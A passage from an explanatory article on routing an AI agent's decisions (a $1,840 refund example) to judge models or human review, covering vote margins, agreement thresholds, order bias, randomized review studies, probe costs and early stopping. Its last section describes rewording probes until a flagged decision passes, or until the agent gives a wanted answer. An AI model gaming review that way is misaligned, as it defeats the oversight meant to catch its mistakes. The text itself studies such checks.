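A better rule is to call the judge only when the vote is close, as Lee and colleagues did in the last row of the table. One of their measures was the top-two margin, the gap between the vote shares of the two most common answers. If there is no data for choosing a threshold, they suggest calling the judge when the margin is below 0.5. With ten refund answers, a split of seven, two and one has a margin of exactly 0.5, so the majority would stand. A split of six to four has a margin of 0.2 and would go to the judge.

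This method beat a vote among five proposals by 5.5 percentage points on WebArena-Lite and 11.8 on Online-Mind2Web, in both cases using the threshold that worked best on the test tasks. The WebArena-Lite gain amounts to about nine tasks, and the success rate there falls from 47.9% at the best threshold to 45.6% when averaged over all the thresholds tried. The Online-Mind2Web gain is harder to attribute to chance, but voting did worse there than taking a single proposal. Compared with a single proposal, the method gained 9.4 points and used more than five times as many tokens.

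These votes came from repeating the same prompt, not from rewording it. A vote among variants might do better, since it can cancel some effects of wording and order, but the experiment didn't test this. Variants that start from one frozen state also share most of their evidence, which makes their agreement less informative. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (Chen, Nian and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between software fixes by how similarly the model processed them internally. Among fixes proposed from the same point in a run, agreement identified the successful ones with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.59. Among fixes from separate attempts at the whole task, the AUROC was 0.64.

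A vote also doesn't account for the cost of each mistake. In the six-to-four split, a majority vote would result in paying the refund. But a review costs $20 and a wrong refund could cost $1,840, so four answers in favour of human review are enough reason to send the case to a person.

### Requiring more agreement

A stricter rule is to act only if nearly all the answers agree, and otherwise stop. *IRIS* (Manna, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a research agent that computes how a crystal's energy changes as its atoms move. When an automatic check fails, a language model chooses a repair from a short list, which always includes stopping to ask a person.

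The researchers gave 53 such failures to nine recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, ten times each. Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the choices were correct and 2% to 16% were harmful, meaning the model chose a wrong repair. The researchers applied a repair only if at least *k* of a model's ten answers chose it. As *k* rose from one to ten, the program resolved fewer cases without a person, but the share of cases with a harmful repair hardly fell, because the models chose the wrong repairs too consistently for the rule to stop them.

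In one case, the lowest point on an energy map was too close to the map's edge. The map needed to be wider, but no option on the list would widen it, so the right answer was to stop. In 89 of 90 answers, the models chose to add more detail to the existing map. Requiring ten identical answers would not have caught this mistake for eight of the nine models. The instructions caused the mistake by describing every failure of this type as a map with too little detail.

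Restricting the options worked much better. Manna and colleagues had code remove every repair that didn't apply to the type of failure, and stop without asking a model if none remained. Harmful choices fell to 0.17%, and each model chose correctly at least 85% of the time. The researchers wrote these restrictions after studying mistakes on the same cases, so the results would probably be worse on new kinds of failure. For the refund, code could remove "send a replacement" when the machine is out of stock, and "refund" when no receipt is attached, before any model chooses.

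The experiment also counts stopping as harmless. A program that always stopped would have been correct in 41.5% of cases and never counted as harmful, even though it would serve a shop badly.

The order of the list affected some models' accuracy. Manna and colleagues compared each model's accuracy when the right option came first and when it came last. The difference was about two points or less for seven models, but 6.7 points for Gemini 4 Argon and 11.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most accurate of the nine, so a shop can't assume that order doesn't affect an accurate model.

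One precaution is to show the judge the candidates in several orders and accept its choice only if it stays the same. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested this with a Qwen model that picked the best of several images. Its choice changed with the order for 54% of requests. On the other 46%, it beat a random pick by about 2.6 times as much as it did across all requests. If a decision about a refund fails this test, the agent can pass it to a person.

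A stronger model can also judge. *Redefining the Pareto Frontier with AWX* (Gupta, Billa and Amatriain, 2026) describes a system at the travel company Expedia in which cheap models answer first and stronger models handle mainly the cases where the cheap ones disagree. The paper reports that the first stage settled 89.1% of items. This saves money, but any mistake the cheap models share never reaches a stronger model.

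### Whether review improves outcomes

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether reviewing an agent's actions helps. If a shop reviews its hardest refunds, the reviewed ones may turn out worse than the rest even if every review was useful. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly choosing, with equal probability, whether to run each tool call an agent proposed or send it for review. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed the calls and could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. It saw the policy and the conversation but couldn't look anything up.

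The main test simulated retail customer service, with 2,280 runs for each of two agents. For the GPT-5 nano agent, review raised the chance of completing the task, both for calls that read records and for calls that changed them. The gains were clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but uncertain for changing payments. For the Claude Haiku 5.5 agent, review had almost no effect on reading calls overall, though it seemed to help with looking up account details.

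Sawarni and colleagues also tried nine policies on the GPT-5 nano agent, each reviewing only one kind of call. They ran each policy 456 times, and all nine had higher estimated success rates than no review.

These results are encouraging, but GPT-5 nano is a small, older model running with minimal reasoning, and the reviewer was a newer model that reasoned at length. A stronger agent would leave less for a reviewer to fix. The researchers also examined dozens of kinds of call without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so a few of the apparent gains may be due to chance. And because they chose calls at random, not by instability, we can't tell from the results whether flagged decisions benefit more from review than others.

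A shop could use the same design to test its probe. Among refunds small enough that it can tolerate a mistake, it could send a random half of the flagged ones and a random sample of the passed ones to a person, and let the rest through. If reviewing a flagged refund prevents no more loss on average than reviewing a passed one, the probe isn't helping the shop choose what to review.

### Extra calls and delay

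Testing the $1,840 refund with six variants and the unaltered version would take the shop seven extra calls. Manna and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on decisions of about this size, with roughly 600 tokens of input and a short answer. Each decision cost about one cent. The median time was 2.5 seconds, and 95% finished within 4.3 seconds.

At those rates, seven short questions cost seven cents. Sent one after another, they take about 18 seconds. If the program sends them together, all seven should finish within 4.3 seconds about 70% of the time. Longer reasoning would increase both the cost and the time, but the cost would still be small compared with the $4.30 the probe was worth in the earlier example of an agent with a 1% error rate.

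Re-running the agent's step could cost much more. If one cent pays for 600 tokens of input and an answer, 20,000 tokens of input cost at most about 33 cents. Seven re-runs could therefore cost up to $2.33 before counting the agent's reasoning, and that is more than half of what the probe is worth.

Stopping early saves many of these calls. Suppose any flip sends the refund decision to a person. Suppose also that each variant has a 2% chance of flipping for the 90% of decisions that are stable, and a 40% chance for the 10% that are unstable.

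| When the probe stops | Average number of variants | Unstable decisions missed | Stable decisions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all six variants | 6 | 5% | 11% |
| At the first flip, or after six | 5.4 | 5% | 11% |
| At the first flip, or after three agree | 2.8 | 22% | 6% |
| At the first flip, or after two agree | 1.9 | 36% | 4% |

Stopping at the first flip never changes the result, because one flip is enough to trigger a review. But it saves few calls, since most decisions are stable and go through every variant. Stopping after two matching answers saves about two-thirds of the calls but misses 36% of the unstable decisions. The shop can miss fewer by starting with the kinds of variant that exposed the most mistakes in past cases.

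Early stopping can also make the customer wait longer. The program has to check each answer before continuing, so three short questions in a row take about 7.5 seconds, usually longer than seven sent together. The shop may as well send short questions all at once. For expensive re-runs, it could send two together and add the other four only if it wants stronger evidence.

### Rewording until the answer suits

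Repeating a probe with new wordings after it flags a decision gives the decision more chances to pass without making it more stable. Suppose a fifth of all wordings would flip a refund decision. Six variants will all agree about 26% of the time. If the program tries six new variants whenever it finds a flip, the refund has a 78% chance of passing within five attempts.

People can also reword a question until the agent gives the answer they want. If a manager wants fewer refunds and the agent answers "decline" under one wording in five, ten attempts will produce at least one "decline" 89% of the time. The manager can then cite that answer as the reason for a decision they had already made.

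Checking only the variants that flipped can make the flip rate too low. Some of them will have real faults, and removing those is reasonable, but variants that agreed with the pending decision may have the same faults and would still be counted. Whoever checks the variants should read all of them, preferably without seeing the answers, and replace the faulty ones.

The program should set the variants, their number and the threshold before it collects any answers, and log every run. It should repeat the probe only if something relevant has changed, such as a new fact in the frozen state or a corrected fault in a variant. If the answers still split, the refund decision should go to a person, with both sets of answers attached.
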